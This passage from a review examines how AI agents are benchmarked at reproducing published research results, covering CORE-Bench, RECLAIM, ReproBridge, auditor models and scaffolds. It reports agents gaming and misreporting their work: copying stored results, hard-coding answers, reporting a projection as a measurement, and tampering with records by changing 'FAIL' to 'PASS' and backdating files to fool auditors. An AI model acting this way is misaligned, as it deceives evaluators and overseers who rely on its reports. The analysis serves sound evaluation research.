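| Altering a quantity in the intended formula | The agent divides by a smaller number of test cases than it ran. |
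| Choosing which result to report after seeing the values | The agent runs ten seeds and reports the one closest to the paper. |
| Computing the wrong statistic | The paper reports a mean and the agent reports a median. |

The auditor invalidates a result only if it can point to evidence of a violation, the violation had a material effect, and the Refuter failed to overturn the finding. Uncertain cases count as valid. A crash, a difference in hardware or a wrong number is not in itself a violation.

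Wang and colleagues ran two versions of the auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex CLI and Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. Both inspected the same results, all of which matched numerically. The table covers the attempts that started from the authors' original code.

| Agent | Matching results | Invalid according to GPT-5.6 Sol | Invalid according to Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 805 | 63 | 41 |
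| Claude Sonnet 5 | 838 | 51 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 961 | 43 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 869 | 173 | 119 |

GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 330 of the 3,473 matches (9.5%). Claude Opus 5 rejected half as many, and none of the 961 it had produced itself. It may be lenient toward its own work, but it was also less sensitive in general. The published figures can't separate the two explanations. An evaluator can avoid possible self-leniency by using an auditor from a different developer than the model being audited.

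To find out which auditor was more accurate, two people reviewed 818 results from eight randomly chosen papers, including results that neither auditor had flagged. Half the results came from the original code and half from versions that ReproBridge had repaired and documented. The reviewers judged 39 invalid.

| Auditor | Flagged | Correctly flagged | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
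| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 31 | 8 | 88.6% | 79.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 24 | 15 | 85.7% | 61.5% |

Each auditor wrongly flagged only four of the 779 valid results. Their caution about flagging results therefore works as intended, but even the better auditor missed a fifth of the invalid ones. These rates are less certain than they would be with 818 independent results, because many results from the same paper depend on the same run, and one mistake by an agent can invalidate several at once.

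### Records that an agent can change

Two of Wang and colleagues' cases show what an auditor can learn from a run's records and how an agent can undermine those records.

In the timing experiment, an agent reported a projection instead of its measurement. The evidence was that the agent had edited the files between 8 and 17 minutes after the program finished, and that they no longer matched the output captured during the run.

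In the other case, the agent computed its scores properly but tampered with the accompanying records, changing a "FAIL" to a "PASS" and backdating some files. The backdating could have misled an auditor that relied only on file dates.

The scaffold should therefore keep its own copy of the commands and output where the agent can't modify it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that agents currently decide what to record and rarely check their reports against the records.

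### What each remedy misses

Hiding the target number is easy and can be done before the agent starts, but the agent still needs the paper, which contains the same numbers. All 11 copies from the paper happened this way. Hiding the target also doesn't help if the model memorized the number during training.

Removing stored outputs could have prevented up to 19 of the 30 copies in Baek and Pradel's sample. An evaluator can clear the saved output from a notebook and leave its code intact. Stored files are harder to remove, because last-mile reproduction needs the raw data, and someone has to separate the data files from those that contain the answers. Evaluators can also easily overlook a shortcut until an agent uses it. Nadgir and colleagues found that weaker agents had not got far enough in CORE-Bench to exploit the shortcuts in its tasks.

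Auditing can in principle catch any kind of copying, as well as subtler substitutions such as the timing estimate. But it needs complete and honest records, and the auditing model misses some violations even when the records are good. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), which uses agents to re-analyse published empirical studies, makes auditing easier by requiring every number in the final report to come from a script that has passed an audit. A number that the agent merely states is rejected.

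Rerunning the script in a clean environment produces new records that the agent had no chance to edit, but it doubles the computation. It also doesn't prevent copying, because a results file stored in the artifact is present in the new environment too. Artisan ran every submission in a fresh container and still accepted 21 copied results when the method judge was absent.

The remedies work better together. An evaluator could delete the stored results, keep the paper out of the container, disconnect it from the internet and then rerun the script. If the table still appears, the script did not take it from any of those places. The numbers could still be hard-coded in the script, so someone also has to read it.

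## Results on code already known to run

The best agents solved about a fifth of CORE-Bench's hardest tasks in September 2024 and nearly all of them by December 2025. The benchmark contains only papers whose code someone had already run successfully. Its scores therefore measure how well agents rebuild and run working code, which is only part of what an artifact evaluator does.

### The 2024 design

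Siegel and colleagues took their papers from CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish code, data and the environment needed to run them as a single package, called a capsule. They chose CodeOcean to save labour, because its capsules usually run with little effort.

Of 5,090 CodeOcean capsules, 90 were selected: 37 in computer science, 28 in social science and 25 in medicine. Each had to use Python or R, have a README, label its results clearly and run with a fairly simple command. It also had to be under 10 GB, finish within 45 minutes, give nearly the same results each time and work on a machine outside CodeOcean.

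The researchers then wrote one to eight questions about each capsule's output, 181 in all. An agent might have to report a neural network's test accuracy after ten passes through the training data, or a correlation shown in a plot of kitchen air quality. Every capsule has at least one question that an agent can't answer by guessing.

Each paper appears at three levels of difficulty, which makes 270 tasks.

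| Level | What the agent receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The output of a successful run | Find the answers |
| Medium | The code, instructions and a Dockerfile | Run the container and find the answers |
| Hard | The code, data and README, but no Dockerfile or run script | Install everything, work out the command, run it and find the answers |

Half of the papers are for developing agents and half for testing them, so a test at one level has 45 tasks.

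### The first scores

Siegel and colleagues tested AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, and CORE-Agent, a version of AutoGPT that they had adapted to the benchmark in a few days. They added an automatic check that the answer file contained the right fields, and hints such as advice to work out all the dependencies before running anything.

| Scaffold and model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
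| CORE-Agent, GPT-4o | 60.0% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| CORE-Agent, GPT-4o mini | 44.4% | 32.6% | 16.3% |
| AutoGPT, GPT-4o | 35.6% | 37.8% | 6.7% |
| AutoGPT, GPT-4o mini | 8.9% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

With GPT-4o, CORE-Agent scored almost as high at the Medium level as at the Easy level, but nearly two-thirds lower at the Hard level. It could run a container and read the results, but it struggled to build the environment itself. Raising the spending limit from $4 to $10 per task on the development papers only increased GPT-4o's score from 26% to 31%. Failed tasks cost $2.59 on average, compared with $0.54 for solved ones, because a stuck agent tended to keep trying to install the same library until it reached the limit.

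The results also varied from run to run. Over three runs at the Hard level, CORE-Agent with GPT-4o solved 14 of the 45 tasks at least once but only 4 every time.

### The 2025 leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), describes a public leaderboard for agents that much of the same Princeton group later built. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, including CORE-Bench's Hard level, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. For CORE-Bench, they used a version of CORE-Agent that could work with any model and compared it with a generalist scaffold that had no hints about reproducing papers. CORE-Agent scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons.

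Until late November 2025, the highest score on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard was 51%, from Claude Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent. That run cost $412, or about $18 for each task it solved. OpenAI's o4-mini reached 36% for $45. More computation did not reliably improve scores. Opus 4.1 scored no higher than 42% when allowed more reasoning.

The team also used a language model to search the agents' logs. On CORE-Bench, they found that some agents had hard-coded plausible answers, and that agents almost never finished a run without a failed tool call, even when they solved the task.

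### From 42% to 95%

The HAL team reported that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 42% in CORE-Agent. The leaderboard's page for the model, *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, also lists 33% in the generalist scaffold. Nicholas Carlini then ran the model in a scaffold based on Claude Code and got 78%. Sayash Kapoor's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) compares CORE-Agent with the Claude Code scaffold for four models.

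| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5 solved 35 tasks in Claude Code and 19 in CORE-Agent. The Claude Code run cost $87, about half the $169 for the CORE-Agent run. The leaderboard's prices don't include discounts for text the model has already processed, so the real costs may differ.

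Kapoor was unsure why the gap was so large. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well in its own scaffold, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, written for weaker models, may hinder stronger ones.

Carlini also noticed that the grader was rejecting correct answers. Where the prediction interval had no width, a tiny rounding difference counted as an error. Some questions had more than one reasonable reading. The HAL team checked the answers by hand, accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight affected tasks, and dropped the task with the missing dataset. The score rose to 95%, with two failures in the remaining 44 tasks. (Seven newly accepted answers would be enough to get from 35 to 42, so one of the eight had presumably counted as correct already.)

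Kapoor declared the benchmark solved on 3 December 2025. The score rose from 42% to 95% partly because the scaffold was better and partly because the grading was more lenient. Only the Claude Code run has a hand-checked score on the leaderboard, so the fair comparison between scaffolds uses the scores before hand-checking, 42% and 78%.

The team behind Princeton University's *HAL* has paused adding new models, according to its home page. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard has no entry for later models such as GPT-6 Astra, but researchers still consult it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, cites the leaderboard as it stood on 19 September 2026. The most recent systematic results come from Nadgir and colleagues' June 2026 re-examination, which covers models up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

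### Faulty tasks and shortcuts

The hand-checking in December 2025 mainly fixed cases where the grader had rejected correct answers. Nadgir and colleagues also checked the successes for answers that agents had obtained without reproducing anything. They had a language model flag suspicious steps in the agents' logs, then read the logs of every failed task and every flagged one.

They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks.

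| Error | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grading error | 7 | A text file gives the full value and a figure gives it rounded, but the grader accepts only the rounded one |
| Unsolvable task | 4 | A dataset is no longer online |
| Unclear or faulty question | 3 | The agent must report the best test accuracy, but the question doesn't specify which test set |
| Wrong reference answer | 1 | The question is about the highest value on an axis, and the stored answer is the lowest |

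Agents could take shortcuts on 20 tasks, four of which also had errors. In one, the agent had to name the blue line in a plot, which it could guess because the plotting library assigns colours in a fixed order. In another, it could count the rows marked "TRUE" in a data file without running any of the paper's analysis. Altogether, 31 of the 45 tasks had at least one problem.

Some of the faults would have been hard to avoid. One program gave the same answer in three reference runs. After several capable agents had failed the task, the researchers ran the program twice more and found that its answer varied. Another program gave a different result with Python 3.12 and current libraries than it had in the original runs, which used Python 3.6.

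Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added 10. The corrected benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks. Its grader allows for small rounding differences and accepts alternative answers to a few questions.

Scores stayed high on the corrected tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent solved all 39, and five configurations of OpenAI's models in Codex CLI each solved 38. Shortcuts therefore can't explain most of the progress since 2024. They may have helped a little, since Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored 89.7% on these tasks and 95% on the old ones after hand-checking. But the task sets differ, and a gap of that size could easily be chance.

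### What a perfect score on 39 tasks means

Nadgir and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 scored 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 91% to 100%. The interval is for the agent's underlying success rate, which is the share of similar tasks it would solve if given a very large number of them. An agent that sometimes fails can still solve all 39 tasks. If its chance of success is the same on every task and the tasks are independent, the probability of a perfect score is that chance raised to the power of 39.

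| Underlying success rate | Chance of solving all 39 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 68% |
| 95% | 14% |
| 91% | 2.5% |
| 85% | 0.2% |

So an agent with a true rate of 95% would get a perfect score about one time in seven. At 91%, perfect scores become rare enough that the interval stops there. The researchers use a standard formula called the Wilson interval. For a perfect score on *n* tasks, its lower limit is

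*n* ÷ (*n* + 1.96²)

which gives 39 ÷ 42.84, or 91.0%. An agent would need to solve about 380 tasks without a failure to raise the limit to 99%.

The perfect score was also the best of 20 configurations. If each had a true success rate of 95% and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would score 100% is about 95%. The results aren't independent, because all 20 configurations attempted the same tasks, but the top score in a large group usually overstates the true success rate of the agent that achieved it. The five runners-up each scored one task lower.

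The interval applies only to papers that would have passed the same filters. An agent with a true success rate of 97% on those papers could do much worse on a typical artifact.

### Tasks from other fields

Developers had been improving agents on CORE-Bench for more than a year, and may have adapted them to its papers. To check for this, Nadgir and colleagues assembled CORE-Bench OOD ("out of distribution"), with ten tasks from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. They tested 12 configurations, all in Codex CLI. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 (at its highest reasoning setting) scored 100%, and the lowest score was 84% (16 of 19 tasks).

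These results are decent evidence that the agents' skill isn't limited to the original fields, but they are a weak basis for ranking the agents. With 19 tasks, the confidence interval for a perfect score extends down to 83%. By the researchers' test, a gap of almost 29 points between the top and fifth agents would not have counted as a clear difference.

The way the researchers cleaned the task set may also have raised the scores. After running the 12 configurations on 24 tasks, they examined the tasks that agents had failed, removed five as faulty and regraded one. Even if all the faults were genuine, checking only failed tasks can only find errors that lower the scores. The published results come from the same 12 runs.

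The new tasks also resemble the old ones in everything but their field. They too are capsules, written at the same time as the original benchmark, so CORE-Bench OOD tests how well agents handle an unfamiliar subject but doesn't test them on messier releases.

### One model in several scaffolds

Nadgir and colleagues ran three models in several scaffolds on the corrected benchmark. The "developer's own" scaffold is Codex CLI for GPT-5.4 and Claude Code for the Claude models.

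| Model | Developer's own | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% | 84.6% | 51.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% | 82.1% | 100% |

CORE-Agent produced both the best and worst results in the study. With GPT-5.4 it solved 20 tasks, while Codex CLI solved 37 with the same model at the same reasoning setting. The time limit can't explain the gap, since CORE-Agent had the longer one. Based on the lower score alone, GPT-5.4 would seem unfit for the job.

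Part of the explanation is how the agents got answers from figures. An agent can look at the picture or calculate the value from the data behind it. GPT-5.4 read a picture in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs and 1% of its Codex CLI runs. Reading a picture worked 93% of the time when the authors' code had run cleanly, but about half the time when the agent had given up on that code and was looking for another source. The researchers attribute most of CORE-Agent's deficit to such fallbacks. Opus 4.6 read pictures in 31% of its CORE-Agent runs and still solved every task, so reading pictures does little harm if the code has run properly first.

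A model can also get the same score in two scaffolds while solving different tasks. Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks in each of OpenCode and CORE-Agent, but its results differed between the two on 12 tasks. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each solved every task in at least one scaffold. Trying a second scaffold after a failure could therefore help an evaluator, though without an answer key it may be hard to tell which attempt failed.

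The gap between scaffolds that made news in 2025 is much smaller on the corrected benchmark, v1.1. Opus 4.5 originally scored 36 points higher in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, but on v1.1 the difference is less than eight points. The tasks and the grader had both changed by then, and perhaps details of the setup too, so it isn't clear how much of the original gap came from the scaffold's effect on reproduction.

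Updating a scaffold can affect scores as much as switching to a different one. With GPT-5.1, version 0.122 of Codex CLI scored about 40% higher than the later version 0.130.0. The later version ran about two-thirds as many commands and produced a quarter as much output. A published score is therefore hard to interpret without the scaffold's version number.

### Cost and confidence

When agents are nearly equal in accuracy, price may be a better basis for choosing between them. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting both solved 38 of the 39 tasks in Codex CLI, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost roughly 60% less. The number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) is a poor predictor of cost, because developers charge different rates and some scaffolds, though not CORE-Agent, reuse earlier text at a discount.

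An evaluator also needs to know which results to trust. Nadgir and colleagues ran five models in Codex CLI five more times each and asked the agent after each run how confident it was in its answer. The agents passed 93% of the time, but their average stated confidence was 32%. If an evaluator had asked a person to check every result with a confidence below 50%, most of the results checked would probably have been correct.

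Evaluators can't easily work around the agents' low confidence by checking only the least confident results, because no agent's confidence seemed to separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones better than random guessing would. Confidence fell as the number of failed commands rose, but the number of failed commands had no relation to whether the final answer was right.

If each of the 25 rounds covered all 39 tasks, a 93% pass rate leaves only about 70 failed runs, many of them probably on the same tasks. With so few failures, the test might have missed a modest ability to spot errors, but it does show that the stated percentages are unusable as they stand.

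The agents in the RECLAIM benchmark erred in the other direction overall, reporting far more successes than the auditor confirmed. Their tasks were harder, and they stated whether they had succeeded rather than estimating a probability. An evaluator could not rely on the agent's own assessment in either case.

Consistency has improved more. In the five repeated rounds, the most accurate agent also had the least variation in outcomes from run to run. CORE-Agent was much less consistent in 2024, when it solved only four tasks in all three of its runs.

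### What the choice of working code does to the scores

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises CORE-Bench for a clear selection bias toward projects that were already reproducible. Siegel and colleagues openly chose such projects. They wanted to test agents, and a task that nobody can complete reveals little about an agent's ability. They knew their papers were unusual, having counted only 18 fully reproducible papers among 28 with code and data in a 2022 reproducibility challenge for machine learning.

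The Hard level restores some of the difficulty, but not all of it, by withholding the Dockerfile and run script. Kapoor points out that the 45-minute limit excludes long experiments, and that agents have to reproduce only selected results, not a whole paper. The other selection rules excluded untidy releases.

A CORE-Bench score is therefore the probability that an agent gets the right result, given that the code works and the release is tidy. It is useful to an evaluator mainly for interpreting failures. Suppose 40 of 100 artifacts can be made to work, the share that ran fully in Muttakin and colleagues' sample of software engineering papers. An agent that succeeds on 95% of working artifacts will reproduce 38 and fail on 62, and 60 of those failures (97%) will be due to the artifact. An agent at the 2024 level of 21% will reproduce about eight and fail on 92, and about a third of those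 failures will be due to the agent.

This reasoning works only if the 95% also applies to ordinary artifacts, and it may not. Most of the artifacts that ran in that sample needed changes first, and their authors had not packaged them for a site where anyone can rerun them.

CORE-Bench also can't measure how often an agent claims to have reproduced something that doesn't reproduce, because that requires artifacts known to fail. It was meant to contain only tasks with a correct answer, and "this artifact does not work" is never that answer, so an agent isn't penalized for always producing a plausible number. In the example above, if the agent reported a false success on 10% of the 60 broken artifacts, it would add six false reproductions to its 38 real ones, and about one in seven of its reported successes would be wrong.

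## How success depends on what the authors released

Every paper in CORE-Bench came with code that someone had already run. Conference evaluators can't count on this, because authors may withhold a trained model, leave out a script or release no code at all. Two benchmarks show how much these omissions affect reproduction. RECLAIM (September 2026) compares papers whose authors released different things, while ReproBridge (November 2026) uses the same papers throughout and improves their artifacts.

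### How RECLAIM sorts papers

Salunkhe and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025. An agent read each paper and looked for its code, data and weights (the values a model learns in training, which let others use it without retraining it). The agent completed these checks for 687 papers, and 90% of those fell into three tiers.

| Tier | What the authors released | What an agent has to do | Share of the 687 | Papers in the benchmark |
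|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Code, data and weights | Run or evaluate the model | 33% | 34 |
| Retrain | Code and data, but no weights | Train the model, then evaluate it | 44% | 33 |
| Reimplement | No code, though the data is public | Write the method from the paper | 13% | 33 |

The other 10% had no experiments or depended on material that the agent could not obtain.

The researchers checked 200 papers by hand and chose 100, about a third from each tier. They excluded papers that rely on a paid AI service or need more than 96 H100-hours (one hour on one H100 processor). Each paper has one fixed result to reproduce and an allowance of 8, 32 or 96 H100-hours, depending on the estimated size of the experiment.

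Four agents, all using the same simple scaffold, each attempted every paper once, for 400 attempts in total. Three used models with public weights (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7), and the fourth used Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost. The results therefore exclude the strongest publicly available models, and the success rates are not an upper bound on what agents can do.

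### What missing code and weights cost

| Agent | Run | Retrain | Reimplement | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 27% | 12% | 27% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 26% | 27% | 15% | 23% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15% | 18% | 6% | 13% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9% | 15% | 6% | 10% |
| All four | 23% | 22% | 10% | 18% |

Every agent had its lowest success rate when there was no code. The best rate was 41% with code and weights, 27% with code but no weights, and 15% without code. The evidence that weights matter is weaker. DeepSeek-V4-Flash dropped from 41% to 27% without them, but that difference is small enough to be chance, and the other three agents did slightly better without weights than with them.

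Released weights save an agent from having to train the model, but a repository may hold several versions of it, and the agent can evaluate the wrong one. Agents measured the wrong model, dataset or scale in 18 of 136 attempts in the Run tier and 9 of 132 in the Retrain tier. In the Retrain tier, they more often ran the right experiment but missed the target.

The tiers also differ in the size of their experiments. By the researchers' estimates, the experiments need about 4 H100-hours on average in the Run tier, 12 in Retrain and 19 in Reimplement. Scores fell as experiments got larger, so some of the drop in the last tier may come from harder experiments rather than from what was released. The models may also have seen some of the released code in training, which would inflate the scores in the first two tiers.

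*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* tested two agents on one published analysis of survey data, varying how much information they received. With only a description of the methods, the agents could recover the study's main conclusions but not all of its exact figures. Once they had the original code, both matched every figure. The test covers only one study, but differences between papers can't explain the result.

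### Where the attempts went wrong

A language model read the log of each attempt and assigned it one main outcome.

| Main outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran the right experiment but missed the target | 76 |
| Reproduced the result | 72 |
| Rewrote the method, or part of it, without checking it against the paper | 63 |
| Ran a different experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong model, dataset or scale | 38 |
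| Stopped before producing a number | 31 |
| Could not get past installation problems | 24 |
| Never started the experiment | 13 |
| Reported a stored number in place of its own | 9 |
| No label | 28 |

(The auditor confirmed 73 reproductions. The labelling model put one of them under the wrong model or dataset.)

Installation was the main problem in only 6% of attempts. The most common mistake was rewriting code without checking it, which happened in 63 attempts, 25 of them on papers with released code. In one attempt without released code, MiniMax-M2.7 wrote its own version of a standard method that the paper used for comparison. This version scored 54.2%, while the paper reports 61.4% for the same method, a gap that already showed a fault. The agent still built the paper's new method on top of this version and scored 40.8%, against a target of 65.9%.

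The agent ran the authors' main program in 58 of the 73 successful attempts, compared with 160 of the 299 failed attempts that have a label. Part of this difference arises because agents in the Reimplement tier had no such program to run.

Agents got partial results on many of the papers they failed to reproduce in full. In the Retrain tier, Muse Spark 1.2 reached at least a partial result on 23 of 33 papers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 22 and MiniMax-M2.7 on 9. The agents differed less in the number of papers they fully reproduced, which ranged from 5 to 9.

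Attempts seldom failed for lack of computing time. Failed attempts used 29% of their allowance on average. This is partly because the allowances were generous, as running all 100 experiments once would take an estimated 45% or so of the total. But the agents used only 18.5% of the total. On the 12 papers with the largest allowance, they used 6.2% of it and reproduced one result in 48 attempts.

In one MiniMax-M2.7 attempt, for example, the agent measured an accuracy of 39%, while the paper reports about 46%. It had used 200 test examples from the authors' file, although the paper describes 300. The agent considered rerunning the test on the full set, which it expected to take about 2 of its remaining 31 hours, but decided against it.

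### Faults in complete releases

Even the best agent failed on most papers in the Run tier, where the researchers had confirmed that code, data and weights were all available. Some of these releases contain faults that produce no error message.

The released code for LayerNorm Scaling never switches the method on, because it converts the name of the chosen method to lower case and then compares it with a name in capitals. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found this error by comparing the repository with an older copy of the code in the paper's supplement. It corrected two lines and reproduced the result.

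Another paper's training program accepts a setting of 0.9 but never passes it to the model, so the model uses 0.5 without warning. Muse Spark 1.2 added the missing argument, and its five runs averaged 98.90, compared with 98.89 in the paper.

A third release has an option that nobody can turn off, because the program treats the word "False" as true. Qwen3.6-27B noticed that the results were identical whether the option was set to on or off and correctly identified the cause. It then reported the result with the option on as a successful reproduction of the result with the option off.

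Even with a complete release, the agent must still judge what the output means. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) found that the best of five agent setups succeeded on about half of its tasks. Agents had difficulty deciding whether existing output supports a paper's claim, even when they had the artifact.

### Refined artifacts

Someone who gets a difficult artifact to run learns which versions work together, which settings the paper used and which lines need fixing. That knowledge usually stays in a log or a chat, and the next person starts again. Wang and colleagues built ReproBridge to preserve it in what they call a refined artifact, which has four parts:

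- repaired code, including any programs missing from the release;
- an environment setup that installs compatible packages and fetches the data;
- launchers, which are scripts that run each experiment and extract its result;
- a guide that explains the settings, repairs and unresolved questions.

Claude Opus 5 builds the artifact in three stages, following human-written instructions. First, it reads the paper and the released code and records what each experiment should measure before seeing any results. If the paper and code disagree, it follows the paper and flags the conflict. Second, it creates the environment, runs the experiments and logs every repair and failure. Third, it writes the guide, packages everything and tests the package in a fresh session. A reviewing agent with a separate context checks the plan, the results and the finished package.

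Wang and colleagues tested the refined artifacts on 36 papers from ICML 2026, another machine learning conference. They randomly sampled 50 highlighted papers that had code, then removed 14 that lacked essential files, needed too much computing or relied on closed models. Four agents attempted the same 1,029 tasks, once with the raw code and once with the refined artifact. Each paper had a limit of 24 hours, with eight H100 GPUs for experiments that needed them. The researchers repeated the comparison three times.

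The table gives the average success rates, and the average model fees for one pass through all 36 papers.

| Agent | Success, raw code | Success, refined | Fees, raw code | Fees, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.6% | 90.8% | $392 | $326 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 91.6% | $3,165 | $2,512 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.5% | 93.3% | $1,726 | $1,317 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.2% | 94.7% | $3,480 | $2,865 |
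| Mean | 76.4% | 92.6% | | |

Fees fell by 17% to 24%. The gap between the best and worst agents shrank from 21.6 percentage points to 3.9, which suggests that much of Opus 5's advantage on raw code came from filling in what the authors had left out. The scoring rule also limits the gap, since even faithful runs sometimes fall outside a 95% interval.

### Where the gains came from

In the first of the three rounds, refined artifacts turned 813 failures into successes. In 348 of them the agent had got the wrong number, and in 210 it had not run the experiment successfully. In the other 255 it had reported a matching number that the auditor rejected, for instance because the agent had not measured it properly. Agents apparently take fewer shortcuts when they have a working way to do the measurement.

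One repair corrected released code that labelled 10,000 test images as a single class. Gemini 3.8 Flash got a loss (a measure of error) of 8.898 with the raw code and 2.288 with correct labels, close to the paper's 2.303. For another paper, WBMM, Sonnet 4.6 had failed to install a working combination of packages by itself. Given a list of versions that work on an H100, it ran six more tasks without changing any code.

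Some refined artifacts contain much more than repairs to the released code. FlashOptim released a tool for training models but not the program that trained and tested the language model in its table. ReproBridge added 6,346 lines of code, and Gemini then reproduced all 18 results that it had previously been unable to attempt. This shows that the tool can produce the published numbers, but not that the original release was enough to reproduce them, which is what an artifact evaluator has to decide. An evaluator who uses a refined artifact should therefore list what the agent added.

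Refinement also made some results worse. In 136 cases, an agent succeeded with the raw code and failed with the refined artifact, and 50 of these came from one paper, AuxiliaryMCMC. On that paper, Opus 5 went from 18 successes out of 19 to none. One reason was that it ran out of time and completed only 55 of an experiment's 100 planned rounds, which the auditor treated as a different measurement. Depending on the agent, three to six of the 36 papers had fewer successes after refinement.

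### Which parts matter

Wang and colleagues also ran Sonnet 5 on 287 tasks from 12 of the papers, removing one part of the refined artifact at a time.

| What the agent received | Success |
|---|---|
| Raw code | 73.9% |
| Working folder from an earlier attempt by Opus 5 | 81.2% |
| Refined artifact without the repaired code | 87.8% |
| Refined artifact without the environment setup | 88.5% |
| Refined artifact without the guide | 89.2% |
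| Refined artifact without the launchers | 89.9% |
| Complete refined artifact | 93.0% |

Every part of the artifact seems to help, but we can't rank the parts from this experiment. The agent succeeded on 15 fewer tasks without the repaired code and 9 fewer without the launchers. Each condition had only one run, and two papers supplied 115 of the 287 tasks, so a single bad session could change the order. When the researchers removed the code, the environment setup or the launchers, they also deleted descriptions of that part from the rest of the artifact, so the agent could not rebuild it from the guide. The agent could still sometimes redo the work itself. Without the environment setup for WBMM, for example, Sonnet 5 put together a working set of packages and produced measurements for all 58 tasks.

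The working folder contains the code, scripts and logs that Opus 5 left behind, but not the results or any standard guide. Passing on this folder gained about 7 points, compared with 19 for the complete refined artifact, although the two took similar resources to produce.

### Whether refinement pays for itself

Building the 36 refined artifacts cost $5,026 in model fees, or about $140 per paper. A single attempt by Opus 5 on the raw code cost about $97 per paper.

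Savings in later fees recover the cost of refining the artifacts slowly. Wang and colleagues calculate that someone would have to rerun all 36 papers 8 times with Sonnet 4.6, 9 times with Opus 5 or 13 times with Sonnet 5 to break even. They give no figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but at a saving of $66 per rerun of all 36 papers, it would take 77 reruns. None of these figures include the cost of graphics processors, audits or maintenance. Lower fees for the same agent are a weak reason to refine artifacts, because few will get that much use.

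Refining artifacts is easier to justify if it allows a cheaper agent to do the work. Gemini with refined artifacts succeeded slightly more often than Opus 5 with raw code, at less than a tenth of the fees. On that comparison, refinement pays for itself on the second pass. It might do so sooner if authors refined their own artifacts, since they already know the settings that an agent has to work out, but nobody has measured this.

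Agents also scored higher with better packaging in two smaller tests. On the 45 hardest CORE-Bench tasks, refined artifacts raised Sonnet 4.5's score from 62% to 73%, a difference of five tasks, and cut the median session from 33 minutes to 14. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) tested a different way to package a paper and its code for agents. On 150 tasks from 15 papers, a score that gives more weight to harder tasks rose from 57.4% to 64.4%. Wang and colleagues point out that those packages also drew on the experts' grading criteria, which may have helped the agents that used them.

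### Why 41% and 76% are compatible

In ReproBridge, four agents given raw code succeeded 76.4% of the time on average. In RECLAIM, agents reproduced an average of only 23% of papers with a complete release, and the best agent reproduced 41%.

Much of the difference comes from how the tasks were chosen. For ReproBridge, five people had already run the experiments, and Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,029 of 1,463 tasks where those runs matched the paper. If the agents had failed all 434 other tasks, their average would have been about 54%. Salunkhe and colleagues checked that the released files existed, but not that they reproduced the published result.

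ReproBridge also used stronger models than RECLAIM and ran them in their developers' own scaffolds at high effort settings. Model fees per paper were $97 for Opus 5 in ReproBridge and about 15 cents for DeepSeek-V4-Flash in RECLAIM, though each ReproBridge paper had 29 tasks on average and the two models' prices differ greatly. A ReproBridge session could use up to 192 H100-hours per paper, while most RECLAIM papers had an allowance of 8. RECLAIM also ran on Arm processors, for which some packages have no prebuilt version.

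RECLAIM and ReproBridge also differ in their targets and tolerance rules. RECLAIM tests one central result per paper, while ReproBridge tests many table cells. The number of cells matters little, since weighting every paper equally lowers the ReproBridge average only to about 75%.

RECLAIM's figure is probably too low for the best current models, and ReproBridge's is too high for artifacts that nobody has tested, so neither predicts how an agent would do on a typical conference artifact.

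### What authors can do

Researchers have long recommended better documentation, but *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) observes that they have rarely checked whether it leads to more successful reproductions. Muttakin and colleagues did check, using a sample of ICSE artifacts, and found that the well-documented ones ran far more often. The results with agents also suggest that better documentation helps.

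The easiest improvement is a README that gives the exact command for each table. In Baek and Pradel's test of Artisan, three of the four systems (Artisan, OpenHands and mini-swe-agent) solved the same six tasks, and five of those six had clear instructions in the README. One README had a single command under the heading "To reproduce Table 3, run:". The agents had instructions to search the artifact for the table's name, so they found the command immediately. Baek and Pradel do not report how many of the harder tasks had equally clear instructions, so the result suggests that clear instructions help but does not measure their effect.

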